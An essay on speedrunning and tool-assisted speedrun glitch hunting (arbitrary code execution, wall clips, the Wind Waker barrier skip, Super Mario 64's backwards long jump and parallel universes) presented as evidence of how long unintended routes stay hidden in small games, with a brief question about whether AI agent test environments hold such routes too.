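# Speedrunning Glitches and Arbitrary Code Execution as Evidence of Hidden Routes

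## Console games as small, fixed programs

Speedrunning means finishing a video game as quickly as possible. It took shape in the 1990s, when games such as *DOOM* gave players target times to beat and let them save a run as a small file of inputs that other people could play back. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports that speedrun.com, the largest speedrunning site, has 2.4 million registered users and more than 5.4 million runs.

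Runners compete in categories, and each game's players set the rules. A 100% run has to complete most of the optional objectives. An any% run only has to reach the ending, and the rules usually allow glitches, which are behaviour that the game's makers did not intend. Any% therefore rewards finding a shorter route to the ending, even if it looks little like normal play.

To make a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), an author works in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and chooses the buttons for each instant instead of playing in real time. The author can go back and change these inputs as often as necessary. TASVideos, the site where many of these authors publish, defines the finished work as an input file meant to play back in exactly the same way every time. Cook and colleagues point out that human runners can match a perfect TAS but never beat it, since anyone could copy the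 inputs of a faster human run into a new TAS.

Both groups have worked for decades on console games of the 1980s and 1990s, and they still find new ways through them, even though the programs are small and anyone can read them.

### One frame at a time

*Super Mario Bros.*, which Nintendo released in 1985 for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), is the best-studied case. McFadden (2020), in *Super Mario Bros. Disassembly*, gives the size of the cartridge as 40 KB. Of this, 32 KB hold the program and its data, about as many characters as a dozen printed pages, and 8 KB hold the graphics. All of it is in read-only memory (ROM), which the game can read but not change. Anything that changes during play must be stored elsewhere, mostly in the console's RAM, which a program can rewrite. The NES has 2 KB of RAM for general use, or 2,048 bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, so it can take one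 of 256 values. Those 2,048 bytes hold Mario's position and speed, the enemies, the timers, the score and the number of the current world.

*SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, an annotated listing by doppelganger and McFadden, shows what the program does from the moment the power comes on. The processor reads its starting address from a fixed location at the top of memory. The program clears the RAM, sets a few values and enters an endless, empty loop. Everything the player sees happens during interruptions of that loop, one for each picture on the screen. At each interruption, the program updates the picture, plays the sound, reads the controllers, counts down its timers, changes the register that supplies random numbers, runs the routine for the current mode of play, and returns to the loop. One such pass is a frame. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*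 (Murphy, 2013) gives the rate as 60.0988 frames a second, usually rounded to sixty. Most games read the controller once a frame, though some read it more or less often.

The controller reading is one byte. NESdev Wiki's *Standard controller* lists its eight bits, one each for A, B, Select, Start and the four directions.

The game state is everything the console holds in memory and registers at one moment. Emulators can copy it to a file, a "savestate", and put it back later, after which play resumes as though nothing had happened in between. If s is the state at frame t and u is the controller byte for that frame, the whole game comes down to one rule applied over and over:

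s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t))

F stands for the program in ROM and the console's circuits, which stay the same from the first frame to the last. Such a system is a state machine. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes video games in general as "giant state machines". The paper studies 237 glitches in four Mario games and traces 45% of them to errors of timing and state, such as a flag that the program failed to clear.

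*Super Mario Bros.* has no randomness of its own. Its random-number register always starts at the same value and changes by a fixed procedure on every frame. Demaine, Viglietta and Williams (2016), in *Super Mario Bros. Is Harder/Easier than We Thought*, conclude that the player is the only real source of randomness, since two games differ because no human presses the same buttons on the same frames twice. The starting state can vary, however. Murphy notes that a real console's RAM holds undefined values or leftovers from the previous game at power-on, while emulators fill it with a fixed pattern. *Super Mario Bros.* clears most of this data but keeps the stored high score if the digits look valid, and players of some games have swapped cartridges in a running console to exploit data left by the previous game.

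### Addresses, pointers and tables

Every byte has an address, a number that gives its location. On the NES, according to NESdev Wiki's *CPU memory map*, the RAM occupies addresses $0000 to $07FF and the cartridge's program usually occupies $8000 to $FFFF (the dollar sign marks base sixteen). Address $075F in *Super Mario Bros.* holds the world number. The byte itself is just a value between 0 and 255. Its meaning depends on the routine that reads it, so two routines can interpret the same value differently. Forward and colleagues list a glitch in which a player with 128 lives loses one and gets a game over. This sort of overflow happens when one part of a program counts upward through a byte's values and another part interprets the upper half of them as negative.

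A pointer is a pair of bytes whose value is an address. A lookup table is a row of values, and the program picks one by its position. Old games constantly combine the two because a table of pointers is a compact way to choose among levels, enemies or pieces of code.

The routine labeled JumpEngine in the listing shows how this works. A byte called OperMode records what the game is doing: 0 for the title screen, 1 for play, 2 for victory, 3 for game over. On every unpaused frame, JumpEngine doubles that number, because each pointer takes two bytes, and uses the result as an offset into a table of four pointers. It then sends the processor to the address stored there, without checking that OperMode is below 4.

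If OperMode held a 4, JumpEngine would read the two bytes just past the end of the table, A0 and 00. They belong to the next routine, which moves characters off the screen, but read as a pointer they give the address $00A0, in RAM, where the game stores the enemies' vertical speeds. The processor would jump there and execute those speeds as instructions. It fetches the byte at the current address, performs the operation that byte encodes, and moves on to the next, without checking whether the bytes were meant as instructions or data. Both are stored as the same kind of bytes, so the processor treats whatever it reaches this way as instructions.

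So a reader can determine from the listing what a 4 in OperMode would do. It is much harder to determine whether any series of button presses could put a 4 there. The reader would have to trace every instruction that can write to that address, including those that write at a variable offset from another address, through every state in which they might run.

### What "fully specified" means

Programmers rarely published the source code of games from this period, so fans rebuilt it. A disassembly translates the bytes of a program back into readable instructions, and a good one is complete. For example, *smb3*, the public disassembly of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, can be assembled into a byte-for-byte copy of the game. For the first *Super Mario Bros.*, Forward and colleagues count just over 8,000 lines of assembly, excluding data, comments and labels, which a patient programmer could read in a few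 weeks. The reconstructed source of *Super Mario 64* (1996) has more than 600,000 lines, most of them in the higher-level language C.

Larger games do seem to have more glitches, though not in proportion to their size. The study's sample has 32 glitches for *Super Mario Bros.* and 115 for *Super Mario 64*, which is less than four times as many in a program with about 75 times as many lines. The comparison is loose because a line of C does more than a line of assembly, and because the glitches came from a fan wiki, which lists only what someone noticed and thought worth writing up.

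Makers of cartridge games also seldom patched them, so a player today faces the same F as a player in 1985. The main exception for Mario is the Japanese Famicom Disk System, an add-on that loaded games from disk into rewritable memory. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* reports that players recently found a way to run their own code in the disk version of the original game.

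A fully specified game has rules that are all fixed, public and exact, and very few things that people study are known so completely.

### Knowing the rules and knowing the routes

A hidden route is a sequence of permitted inputs that reaches the goal in a way the makers did not intend and that nobody has yet found. In the notation above, it is a list of controller bytes u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on that takes the starting state to one the players accept as the ending. The rules determine which lists do this, but a little arithmetic shows why they are hard to find.

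The 2,048 bytes of RAM contain 16,384 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so the RAM has 2^16384 possible states, a number with 4,933 digits. The eight buttons on one controller allow 2^8, or 256, combinations on each frame. One second of play has 60 frames, which allow 256^60, or 2^480, possible input sequences, roughly 3 followed by 144 zeros. A five-minute run, about what a fast player needs for *Super Mario Bros.*, has 18,000 frames and 2^144000 possible input sequences.

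Both figures are upper limits, and neither is close to a count of routes. Most settings of the RAM never arise. For example, the high score is stored in six bytes, with one decimal digit in each. Valid scores therefore use only a million of the 281 trillion values that six bytes can hold, or fewer than four in a billion. Many of the other variables also leave most of their possible values unused.

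Most input sequences lead to the same state as many others. For example, the game ignores the buttons between levels, so different presses there have the same result. Some overlap is inevitable in any game. After 2,048 frames, or 34 seconds, there are exactly as many input sequences as settings of the RAM, and any longer sequences must include some that end in the same setting. The full state is somewhat larger than the RAM. *Memory Architecture*, a description of the console's design, gives it a further 2 KB for graphics, which would move the point where sequences outnumber states to a little over a minute. A sensible search uses savestates and other tools to take advantage of this overlap instead of trying sequences one by one.

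A theorem by Demaine and colleagues shows how much the overlap helps. It allows levels of any size but keeps the real game's small screen, and the game still discards whatever moves well out of view. The number of distinct configurations then grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the level, so a computer could in principle map them all and find the shortest path from the start to the flagpole. If the game kept track of everything off screen, the problem would become PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class.

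The encouraging half of that result is less useful than it sounds, because the constant behind "moderately" is vast. The game tracks positions to a sixteenth of a pixel, which gives Mario about 16.8 million possible positions on a screen 256 pixels square. With six moving objects in view, there are around 10^43 arrangements, not counting speeds, timers or the random-number register. The model also covers only the glitches known in 2016, and it would not cover a glitch that made the processor run the enemies' speeds as code.

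Some later Mario games are even harder to analyze in theory. Demaine, Hall and colleagues (2024) proved in *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* that if the *New Super Mario Bros.* and *Super Mario Maker* games allowed unlimited enemies and unlimited time, no procedure could decide for every level whether it can be finished. Searching through all input sequences would eventually find a solution if one exists, but might never stop if none does. Real consoles have finite memory, so this result does not strictly apply to them, and a large enough computation could answer any question about their routes, although for any interesting game nobody can carry out that computation.

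Instead, people have a record of what they have found. Most of the striking finds are of three kinds. A sequence break lets the player reach a part of the game before meeting the conditions for entering it, often by passing through a wall that should have been solid. A wrong warp makes a door, pipe or level change load the wrong destination, sometimes the game's ending. Arbitrary code execution makes the processor run data that the player controls as if it were part of the program, which lets the player make the game do almost anything the console can do.

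Many of these finds came ten, twenty or forty years after release, in programs that thousands of people had played exhaustively and a good number had read line by line. Nobody can point to a hidden route or count those that remain, because a route stops being hidden once somebody finds it. But it is possible to estimate how many remain from how long the known ones stayed hidden and what kind of search found them.

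The question is how far such an estimate applies beyond games. A game is one example of an environment, meaning something with a state, a set of permitted actions and a goal. Office software is another, and so is a test in which developers give an AI agent a task and score the result. Determined searchers took decades to find some unintended routes in programs of a few tens of kilobytes, even with every rule in plain view. What should we expect of environments that are larger, change from month to month, and have been searched by far fewer people?

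## How glitch hunters search

On an ordinary console, a player who wants to test an idea has to play to the right spot, try it once and start over. Emulators remove most of that work for TAS authors. Some emulator tools make each attempt quicker, and others help an author decide which attempts are worth making.

### Cheaper attempts

Frame advance stops the emulator after every frame, so the author can take as long as needed to choose the buttons for the next one. Rerecording combines this with savestates. When the author loads a savestate, the emulator restores both the game and the list of inputs that led to it, and recording continues from there. The guide on TASVideos teaches the method with a small exercise in finding the first frame on which a button press gets past the title screen. The author makes a savestate early, waits until a press clearly works, notes the frame number, then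 reloads and tries earlier frames until the earliest one that works is clear. According to the guide, much of the craft is repeating a short segment like this until it stops improving.

Emulators count rerecords. *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, 2026) reports 70,432 for a run of *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, lasting 7 minutes and 45 seconds. *Submission #10765* (Challenger, 2026) reports 62,095 for just over seven minutes of *Prince of Persia* on the Super Nintendo. Both average about two and a half rerecords per frame of the finished run. HappyLee's run reuses a lot of play from a 2017 TAS, so its count does not measure a single stretch of work.

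Seventy thousand attempts is a lot for a person, but it covers almost nothing of the game. With 256 button combinations per frame, it is barely enough to try every two-frame input sequence at a single spot, so a glitch hunter has to know where to look.

### Seeing what the program does

Much of the data in RAM, including Mario's exact speed, never appears on screen. To find the address that stores his speed, a glitch hunter searches for bytes that changed whenever his speed changed and stayed the same whenever it didn't, until only a few candidates remain. The emulator can then display the value at that address on every frame.

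In *Your glitch discoveries*, a TASVideos thread where members explain how they found glitches, veteran TAS author MUGG describes studying the character's speed in the Game Boy game *Trip World*. MUGG saw that the speed behaved differently after pauses of different lengths. The game reduced the speed only on every sixteenth frame, so a player who pauses on exactly those frames never slows down. Watching the memory address that stores the speed also helped MUGG find several clips, because some enemies push the character sideways with a one-frame burst of speed, which can be enough to put the character inside a wall.

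Watching a memory address shows that its value changed, but not which instruction changed it. TASVideos' *Memory observing* explains that glitch hunters can find the instruction by setting breakpoints, which halt the emulator mid-frame when the processor reads, writes or executes a chosen address. They can also keep a trace log, a file of every instruction the processor ran, and follow it back from a strange result to its cause. The disassembly then shows what the routine was meant to do. These tools work best once something odd has happened, because the glitch hunter then has one address and one moment to investigate instead of the whole program.

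Glitch hunters also write small scripts that run inside the emulator. A script can put the game into a chosen situation for a test, or try every variation of a short input and keep the best. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *History*, a dated log of discoveries in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* (2002), mentions a batch of new clips found in spring 2024 with one improved script. Unlike the fuzzers that software testers use to generate inputs in bulk, these scripts rely on a person to pick the wall and the move to vary.

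Some hunters edit the game itself. Cook and colleagues mention a modification of *Final Fantasy IX* that removes the cutscenes, which shortens a practice run by several hours. Randomizers, which shuffle a game's items or doors, can put players in situations that rarely arise in the normal order of play. In June 2021, a *Wind Waker* player using a randomizer accidentally found a way to manipulate salvaged items, and the trick worked reliably by the next day. But an edited game is a different program, so a glitch found in it may not exist in the original.

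The same caution applies to emulators. *Wind Waker* authors on TASVideos complain that Dolphin, the GameCube emulator, does not match the console when the game runs short of memory, a condition that an important group of glitches depends on. They have therefore had to plan routes that use these glitches largely by trial and error. A more accurate emulator would let them explore the glitches with the ordinary tools.

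### From oddity to route

MUGG's account of *Super Mario Land 2* shows how a find develops. By about 2008 MUGG knew that rapid pausing could garble the map. In 2011 MUGG noticed that pausing during lag could also reset the game or disturb the blocks above Mario's head. Another hunter, Spikeman, worked out that this happened because the bug could send the processor into RAM, where it ran whatever bytes were at address $A201. Now that the hunters knew which bytes mattered, MUGG, with help from Masterjun, got the game to run bytes at that address that sent the processor to the routine that finishes the game. A complete run followed soon after.

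Before anyone can build a setup and use a glitch, someone has to notice an oddity, reproduce it, and explain it in terms of the code. Different people often do these jobs. In *The Lost Levels*, one player accidentally crashed the game in March 2025 and posted the crash, a second confirmed that it could lead to code execution, a third devised the payload (the instructions for the console to run), and a fourth made the first full TAS.

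Hunters cannot reliably reproduce many of the glitches they find. One contributor to the thread saw the character in *Sonic Advance* fall to the bottom of the screen and stay there, and had still not reproduced it more than a decade later. Another used an unexplained double hit on a boss in a published run of *Beauty and the Beast*, then improved the movement just before the fight and could no longer reproduce the double hit.

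Some glitches are known for years before anyone finds a use for them. HappyLee thought of a clip through a wall in *The Lost Levels* in 2018, but it reached the next pipe on exactly the same frame as the existing route, so it saved no time until the code-execution run. The *Prince of Persia* glitch took longer to put to use. If the player picks "Game End" from the pause menu on the last frame before a change of room, the game runs one more frame with the next room half loaded, and a stray write can change the number of the current level. A player posted a short TAS of the glitch in 2014. Serious study began in 2018, when an attempt to repeat that TAS failed at the third corruption. Challenger's run, which uses the American version of the game and skips 15 levels in the first minute of play, followed in October 2026.

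Glitch hunters sometimes overlook a useful glitch the first time someone finds it. A *Wind Waker* player described a way to hover through the air in a forum post in August 2007, but the post went unnoticed, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns. Someone else rediscovered the trick in June 2010, and within a day runners had used it to skip a key and a boss. MUGG first encountered a glitch in *Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga* during a livestream, but did not understand it and dismissed it. It happened again while MUGG was making a TAS, and this time it led, through a chain of other glitches, to a way to skip half the game.

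The last delay is between performing a trick with tools and performing it by hand. Cook and colleagues note that players at first considered many *Super Mario Bros.* tricks "TAS-only", meaning possible only in a tool-assisted speedrun, and that some later became possible for people because runners improved or found easier ways to trigger them. In *Wind Waker*, a player skipped the Puppet Ganon boss in June 2010 with a turbo controller, which presses a button faster than a thumb can. No runner did it on a console without one until January 2015.

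### The *Wind Waker* barrier

Partway through *Wind Waker*, the hero, Link, visits a sunken castle to fetch a sword. A bridge there leads to the final area, but a magical barrier blocks it until much later in the game. Runners wanted a way past the barrier for years. According to the ZeldaSpeedRuns log, one player got behind the first of its invisible walls in June 2010, another tested a theory for passing the barrier in 2012, and in May 2016 the player dragonbane0 proposed making the game unload it from memory.

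The first success came in August 2016, in the high-definition remaster. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* reports that a runner called Girtana1 posted a video of Link standing on the far side, without showing how he got there. The community had seen many fakes, and its disbelief led Girtana1 to take the video down. Another runner, LinkOscuro, then got through using a glitch that lets Link slide at enormous speed. The skip had a bounty of at least $800, but some runners found the result disappointing. It seemed to need an item that took so long to fetch that the time saved fell from an hour to about five minutes.

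Nobody could perform the barrier skip on demand. According to Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*, Girtana1 got through again in April 2017 while running software that logged every controller input. Runners soon used that log to work out a fairly consistent method of lining up with a nearby wall and sliding into the barrier. Forward and colleagues write that it took "further more years" to reproduce the first accidental skip, but according to these reports it took about eight months in the remaster. The original GameCube version, which lacks the slide, took until 2019.

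Players got past the barrier with dragonbane0's idea from three years before, which had needed a quick way to fill the memory. On June 27, 2019, a player found a glitch that left an arrow stuck in Link's hand, and on July 2 another player reproduced it and turned it into an endless supply of arrows. Three days later, dragonbane0 used it to skip the barrier. According to Kotaku Australia, the player fires arrows inside the castle until the game starts dropping other objects to make room. The arrows remain in memory when Link walks outside, and the barrier is gone. The skip and other memory tricks found that month cut the best any% time from 3:48:17 to 1:15:20.

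Players also found ways to clip straight through the barrier. One used the push from a bomb in February 2020, and the runner TrogWW used a sword slash in October 2024. According to a member of TASVideos, the game first treats Link as a single point and checks whether the line from his current position to his next one crosses a wall. Rounding errors can leave a tiny gap where two walls meet, and the point can pass through it. A second check pushes Link back unless he has moved about 35 units in that frame. Very few moves cover that distance, but a bomb's push does, and the first frame of a running slash barely does. MUGG had considered squeezing through such a gap early in testing but quickly dropped the idea, assuming that the game checked several points around Link's body.

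The original game therefore had at least three ways through one of its most closely studied obstacles, and runners found none of them in its first sixteen years.

### The *Super Mario 64* upward warp

The other famous accident may not have been a route. During a race on September 21, 2013, a *Super Mario 64* runner called DOTA_Teabag was in the level Tick Tock Clock when Mario suddenly shot up to a higher platform. Hardly anyone noticed until 2015, according to LunaticJ's 2024 video *The Biggest Myth in Speedrunning History*. The clip then reached pannenkoek2012, who works on finishing the game with as few presses of the A button as possible and could use a way to gain height without pressing it. The game has a known upward warp, but The Escapist notes that it typically occurs when Mario jumps between a lower ceiling and a higher one that he can hang from, which was not the situation here.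 Unable to recreate the incident, pannenkoek2012 offered $1,000 to anyone who could, and nobody has claimed the money.

The best clue came from editing the memory. Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit, Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* (2021) reports that pannenkoek2012 changed Mario's height from C5837800 to C4837800, a difference of one bit, and got a very similar warp. The console stores height as a floating-point number, which is a fraction multiplied by two raised to an exponent. The two values decode to −4,207 and −1,051.75. The flipped bit lowers the exponent by two, which divides the height by four. Since the height was negative, Mario rose by about 3,155 units.

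This shows what could have happened to the number, but not what caused it. Press reports settled on a cosmic ray, but pannenkoek2012 called that explanation "a bit far-fetched", as IFLScience's *Radiation From Space May Have Helped A Super Mario Speedrunner Save Time* records, and suggested that some part of the game might be treating the height as a whole number and subtracting from it. Subtracting 1 from the first byte, C5, does give C4. Nintendo Life's *A Rogue Space Particle Could Be Responsible For This Unsolved Super Mario* (2021) nevertheless presented the cosmic ray as pannenkoek2012's own theory.

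Members of TASVideos argued over whether the game's own code could be responsible. One side pointed out that people had spent many hundreds of hours looking for the warp in the reconstructed source, and that ruling out a software cause was one of the main motives for reconstructing it. A skeptic replied that reading code is a hard way to learn how an area of memory can change, and that the only frame-by-frame recreation of the run they knew of had covered 30 of about 300 frames. The skeptic has a point, since failing to find a path in a program this large does not prove that none exists. Ukikipedia's *List of unsolved glitches*, kept by the game's players, also has a section for mysteries since solved. In one of them, Mario was suddenly displaced because a trapdoor had loaded into the wrong slot in memory, an ordinary software fault.

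Still, a hardware fault is the most likely explanation. DOTA_Teabag later said that the cartridge often had to be tilted before the game would start. In 2020 a platform in the same level moved more than once on another runner's console for no apparent reason, and players reproduced the effect by flipping a single bit. However, a TAS author who bought DOTA_Teabag's console and cartridge could not reproduce the warp. LunaticJ also rules out a flipped bit for a similar drop of about 900 units in 2022, but wrongly assumes that a flip always moves Mario by a power of two. The flip that pannenkoek2012 tested moves him by 3,155 units.

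If the hardware caused the warp, it was never a hidden route, because no sequence of inputs would produce it. A single sighting cannot show whether the hardware was the cause, so hunters value input logs highly. The barrier skip became a usable trick once somebody had an input log of it.

### What guides the search

MUGG's post lists 17 finds, and by my count of its explanations, seven came at least partly from chance or casual play.

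Speedrunners are more likely to find glitches by chance because trying to save time takes them into odd corners of a game. Several contributors to the thread found clips while trying to save a frame on a jump or a turn. Others try to cause glitches deliberately. MUGG's standard test is to make two things happen at once, such as dying while pausing or talking while reaching an exit, because programmers tend to handle each event separately. In *Bubble Ghost*, bursting the bubble just as it touches an exit makes it reappear on the other side of the room.

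How much people search for glitches depends on how many of them care about the game. Forward and colleagues suspect that very few people still look for bugs in the old spreadsheet *Lotus 1-2-3*. Interest in a single game also rises and falls. The ZeldaSpeedRuns log has no new *Wind Waker* trick between August 2007 and March 2010, and then 17 entries in 13 days of June 2010. The game's code had not changed in the meantime, so the gap reflects a lack of searching or reporting rather than a lack of glitches.

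Hunters also search where a glitch would save time. They worked on the barrier for years because everyone could see what lay behind it, while glitches with no obvious benefit get a line in a forum post. The community's rules also affect how useful a glitch is. MUGG recalls that TAS authors once frowned on resetting the console mid-run or using a foreign version of a game, and now accept both if they save a second.

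The third guide is analogy. Cook and colleagues note that hunters try what has caused glitches in other games, since games often share engines or ways of doing things. TrogWW brought a fast way of sliding to *Wind Waker* in 2017 after another player had found it in *Skyward Sword*, a later Zelda game. Analogy makes a huge space manageable, but hunters who use it tend to look for the kinds of glitch they already know. *Wind Waker* lets a second player help through a Game Boy Advance plugged into the console, and the game disables this feature in the final dungeon. In September 2024 a player found that unplugging the device twice brings the feature back, which made a difficult boss skip much easier. MUGG thought this should have been obvious to test. Another player had tried it long before, but in a boss's room, where the game's rules for that type of room keep it from working.

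## Sequence breaks: passing a barrier early

The *Wind Waker* barrier skip is a sequence break. Players found tricks like this for years before anyone named them. The name comes from *Metroid Prime* (2002), a GameCube game in which the heroine, Samus, explores a planet and collects equipment that lets her reach new areas. On January 18, 2003, a player named Steven Banks posted on the game's GameFAQs message board about collecting the Ice Beam and the Gravity Suit before fighting Thardus, a boss the makers had intended players to fight first. The phrase "sequence breaking" came up in the discussion that followed and later spread to other games.

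An account on the fan site Metroid 2002, written by someone who took part, describes how players found a higher jump. Samus can roll into a ball and drop bombs whose blasts throw her upward, and players already knew how to chain two blasts to gain height. A player called akiraZ posted a video of an even higher jump, but few people saw its use. Banks then worked out a six-bomb version in which Samus falls onto the fifth bomb, which throws her up to the sixth, and she ends up almost twice as high as before. That is high enough to climb a track that normally requires the Spider Ball item. Metroid 2002's *Ice Beam Before Thardus* explains that climbing this track early puts both items within reach.

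Metroid 2002's *An Introduction to Sequence Breaking* defines the practice as doing things "the developers probably didn't intend", but *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021), a paper on planning speedruns by computer, counts only changes of order that use glitches. By that standard, Banks's jump is a borderline case because every bomb works as it normally does in the game.

Most of the well-known sequence breaks in the Mario games involve glitches, usually a clip through a wall or door. The processor still runs nothing but the game's own code, and the player only gets Mario past the barrier to the next area.

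### Collision correction

On every frame, *Super Mario Bros.* adds Mario's speed to his position, even if something solid is in the way. It then checks whether he overlaps anything solid and, if he does, moves him back out. Mario can therefore be slightly inside a wall for a moment, and players have found two ways to use this.

One example is the wall jump. The game lets Mario jump if there is a block immediately below him, and a brick wall is a stack of separate blocks, each with its own top surface. If Mario runs into the wall in midair and his foot catches on the top of a block, the game treats him as standing on it, and the player can make him jump on that frame. Forward and colleagues attribute this to the game handling the jump before it finishes correcting the movement.

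Mario can also pass through the wall. When he is stuck inside it, the game moves him backward until he no longer overlaps anything. This returns him to the side he came from if he is still facing the way he entered. But if he turns around just before he enters, the game moves him deeper into the wall and out the far side. Runners use this to skip whole sections of a level.

Forward and colleagues reproduced nearly all the glitches they studied in the three older games, but they inferred the causes from what happens on screen, without consulting the code. Their explanations are therefore less certain than the existence of the glitches.

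### The rabbit and the star door

*Super Mario 64* takes place in a castle whose locked doors open when Mario has collected enough stars. One door in the basement requires 30 stars. It leads to the level Dire Dire Docks and to the second of three fights with Bowser, the villain, who holds the key to the upper floors.

Once Mario has 15 stars, a yellow rabbit called MIPS appears in another part of the basement. Mario can catch and carry the rabbit, but he cannot open a door while holding it, so it should never leave that area. Players found that they could push the rabbit partway into an ordinary door, so that it was on both sides at once. Mario could then put it down, walk through, and pick it up from the other side. TASVideos describes how runners used this to bring the rabbit to the 30-star door.

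Mario can get through the door by putting the rabbit down with his back to it. While he holds the rabbit, the game checks that he is within the bounds of the level. He takes up more room with the rabbit in his arms, so when he lets go, the game shifts him back a few pixels to make up for the difference. It does not check his position again after the shift, so he moves into the door and comes out on the other side.

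Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a condition, something changes, and the program continues as though the condition still held. Forward and colleagues found 17 such glitches in *Super Mario 64* and none in the three older Mario games they studied. Another of the 17 occurs when Mario races a turtle, Koopa the Quick, to a flagpole. Coming near the turtle triggers the race, but if Mario is in the air, the clock doesn't start until he lands. A player who flies past the turtle and on from cannon to cannon can land at the flagpole and win in zero seconds.

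### The backwards long jump

The most important trick in *Super Mario 64* works because the game doesn't limit Mario's backward speed. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* reproduces the code, which multiplies Mario's forward speed by 1.5 when he starts a long jump and caps the result at 48 units per frame. Backward speed counts as negative, so it never exceeds the cap.

Normally this does no harm, because drag in the air pulls Mario's backward speed toward 16 before he can jump again. But if something cuts the jump short, such as a stair, a rising elevator or a low ceiling, Mario is back on the ground before the drag has had time to work. He can then jump again and multiply his speed again. Starting from 16 units per frame and ignoring drag, his backward speed grows like this:

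16 → 24 → 36 → 54 → 81 → 122 → 182 → 273 → 410

That takes eight jumps. The game runs at 30 frames a second and allows a jump every other frame, so the sequence lasts about half a second. According to TASVideos, the real gain per jump is between 45% and 50%, so it may take nine.

A speed of 400 units per frame is enough for Mario to pass through a wall he meets head-on. The game divides each frame's movement into quarter steps and checks for walls only where each one ends. If that point is within 50 units of a wall, the game pushes Mario away from it. At that speed, a quarter step covers 100 units, so one step can end in front of this zone and the next behind it.

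The triggers that load a new area are even easier to skip, because the game does not check for them on the quarter steps.

The Cutting Room Floor reports that the routines for riding a turtle shell and moving Koopa the Quick also lack a limit on negative speed. Mario can gain unlimited forward speed too, by repeatedly kicking off walls, but this takes much longer.

Nintendo removed the backwards long jump from the Shindou edition, a Japanese re-release from July 1997. *Backwards long jump glitch*, a draft encyclopedia article by SnowyCinema, dates the earliest known mention in print to the November 2000 issue of a *Club Nintendo* magazine. An earlier mention may well turn up, but if these dates are right, Nintendo fixed the trick more than three years before players are known to have written about it.

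### Number formats and "parallel universes"

The 32-bit floating-point numbers that hold Mario's coordinates in *Super Mario 64* can be enormous. When the game looks for a floor under him or a ceiling over him, it first converts them to 16-bit integers. These run only from −32,768 to 32,767. The conversion drops the fraction, and a number that is too large wraps around by 65,536:

- 1,000.5 becomes 1,000.
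- 40,000.0 becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536.
- 66,536.5 becomes 66,536 − 65,536 = 1,000.

If there is a floor at 1,000, Mario can therefore also stand on it at 66,536, far outside the visible level. The level's floors and ceilings repeat every 65,536 units, forming a grid of copies that players call parallel universes. These copies have no water and few objects, and they have no walls because the game tests walls with the original floating-point numbers.

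The same conversion has a small effect inside the normal map. Because it drops the fraction, a floor can extend up to one unit past the wall beneath it. At some corners, Mario can snap up to the floor from 78 units below instead of the usual 30.

The simplest way to reach a parallel universe is for Mario to cover exactly 65,536 units in each quarter step, or 262,144 per frame. Backwards long jumps multiply his speed, so in theory about 24 of them, taking less than two seconds, would be enough. It is much harder to reach a usable speed and then steer.

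For years players had seen Mario vanish into an invisible area after a backwards long jump on an elevator, but they took it for an ordinary case of leaving the map. In 2015 the TAS author Tyler Kehne identified what was happening and saw that it might open the moat door, which leads from the bottom of the castle moat to the basement. Opening it early would let players skip the first Bowser fight and its key. Players had shown with an edited game that the door worked underwater, but Mario had to run into it within a single frame, before he began to swim. The water kept him from getting low enough to do that.

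The notes to the 2016 run on TASVideos and the site's guide to the game's glitches explain how Mario reaches the door through a parallel universe, where the moat is dry. He builds up speed on an elevator in a side level, then falls out of the bottom of that level and reappears outside the castle. The game keeps his speed through the change of level, and pressing Z as he leaves the water restores it. He then runs along the moat floor in a parallel universe, and his next step brings him back to the real map, right at the door. The first working version required 10 stars to enter the side level, but the team later found a way in that required none.

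The run also had to work on a real console, which crashes when the game tries to convert a number too large for a four-byte integer. Emulators of the time let such a number wrap around. Before anyone knew the cause of the crash, the authors worked around it, partly by keeping the camera in the real map.

Parallel universes also became famous through the A-button challenge that pannenkoek2012 works on. One route required building up speed for 12 hours. According to GamesRadar's *Super Mario 64* page, players replaced that route after seven years with one that saves 14 hours and needs no parallel universes.

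### From 120 stars to none

*Super Mario 64* contains 120 stars, but players normally need only 70 to finish it. With fewer, the staircase to the last Bowser level never ends. The minimum number of stars players had to collect over time roughly shows how much of the intended game they had learned to skip. The dates below are when TASVideos published the first run of each kind, so the tricks are somewhat older.

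| Requirement | First run published | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 70 stars | Intended minimum since 1996 | Normal play |
| 31 stars | No date given | Backwards long jump up the endless stairs |
| 16 stars | November 21, 2005 | MIPS clip through the 30-star door |
| 1 star | August 10, 2007 | Backwards long jump through the same door |
| 0 stars | December 7, 2007 | Backwards long jump past the entrance to Dire Dire Docks |
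| 0 stars and one key instead of two | November 24, 2016 | Moat door, by way of a parallel universe |

The star counts follow from what each star was for. Players who could climb the endless stairs still needed 30 stars for the basement door and one more, from Dire Dire Docks, to reach the second Bowser fight, for a total of 31. The rabbit let them pass the door without 30 stars but appeared only after they had 15, so the total fell to 16. When players learned to get through the door without the rabbit, they needed only the Dire Dire Docks star, which moved the entrance to that level out of the way. A fast enough Mario could go straight past the entrance, which made that star unnecessary too.

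Two TAS authors, Mitjitsu and Swordless Link, made both 2007 runs. In a chat quoted with the 2016 run, Mitjitsu concluded that they could not improve the game any further, "apart from opening the door in the moat, which is impossible." Mitjitsu had just helped to remove the last 16 stars, and the judgment was not overturned for nearly nine years. The 2016 team wrote more cautiously that theirs might be the last major improvement, but that with this game "you can never be sure."

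Tool-assisted times show how much play the sequence breaks removed. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario 64* gives 1:20:41 for all 120 stars and 42:58 for 70 stars without backwards long jumps, both from 2012. A one-key run from July 2021 takes 4:19, about a tenth of the time for 70 stars, the intended minimum, and a twentieth of the time for all 120.

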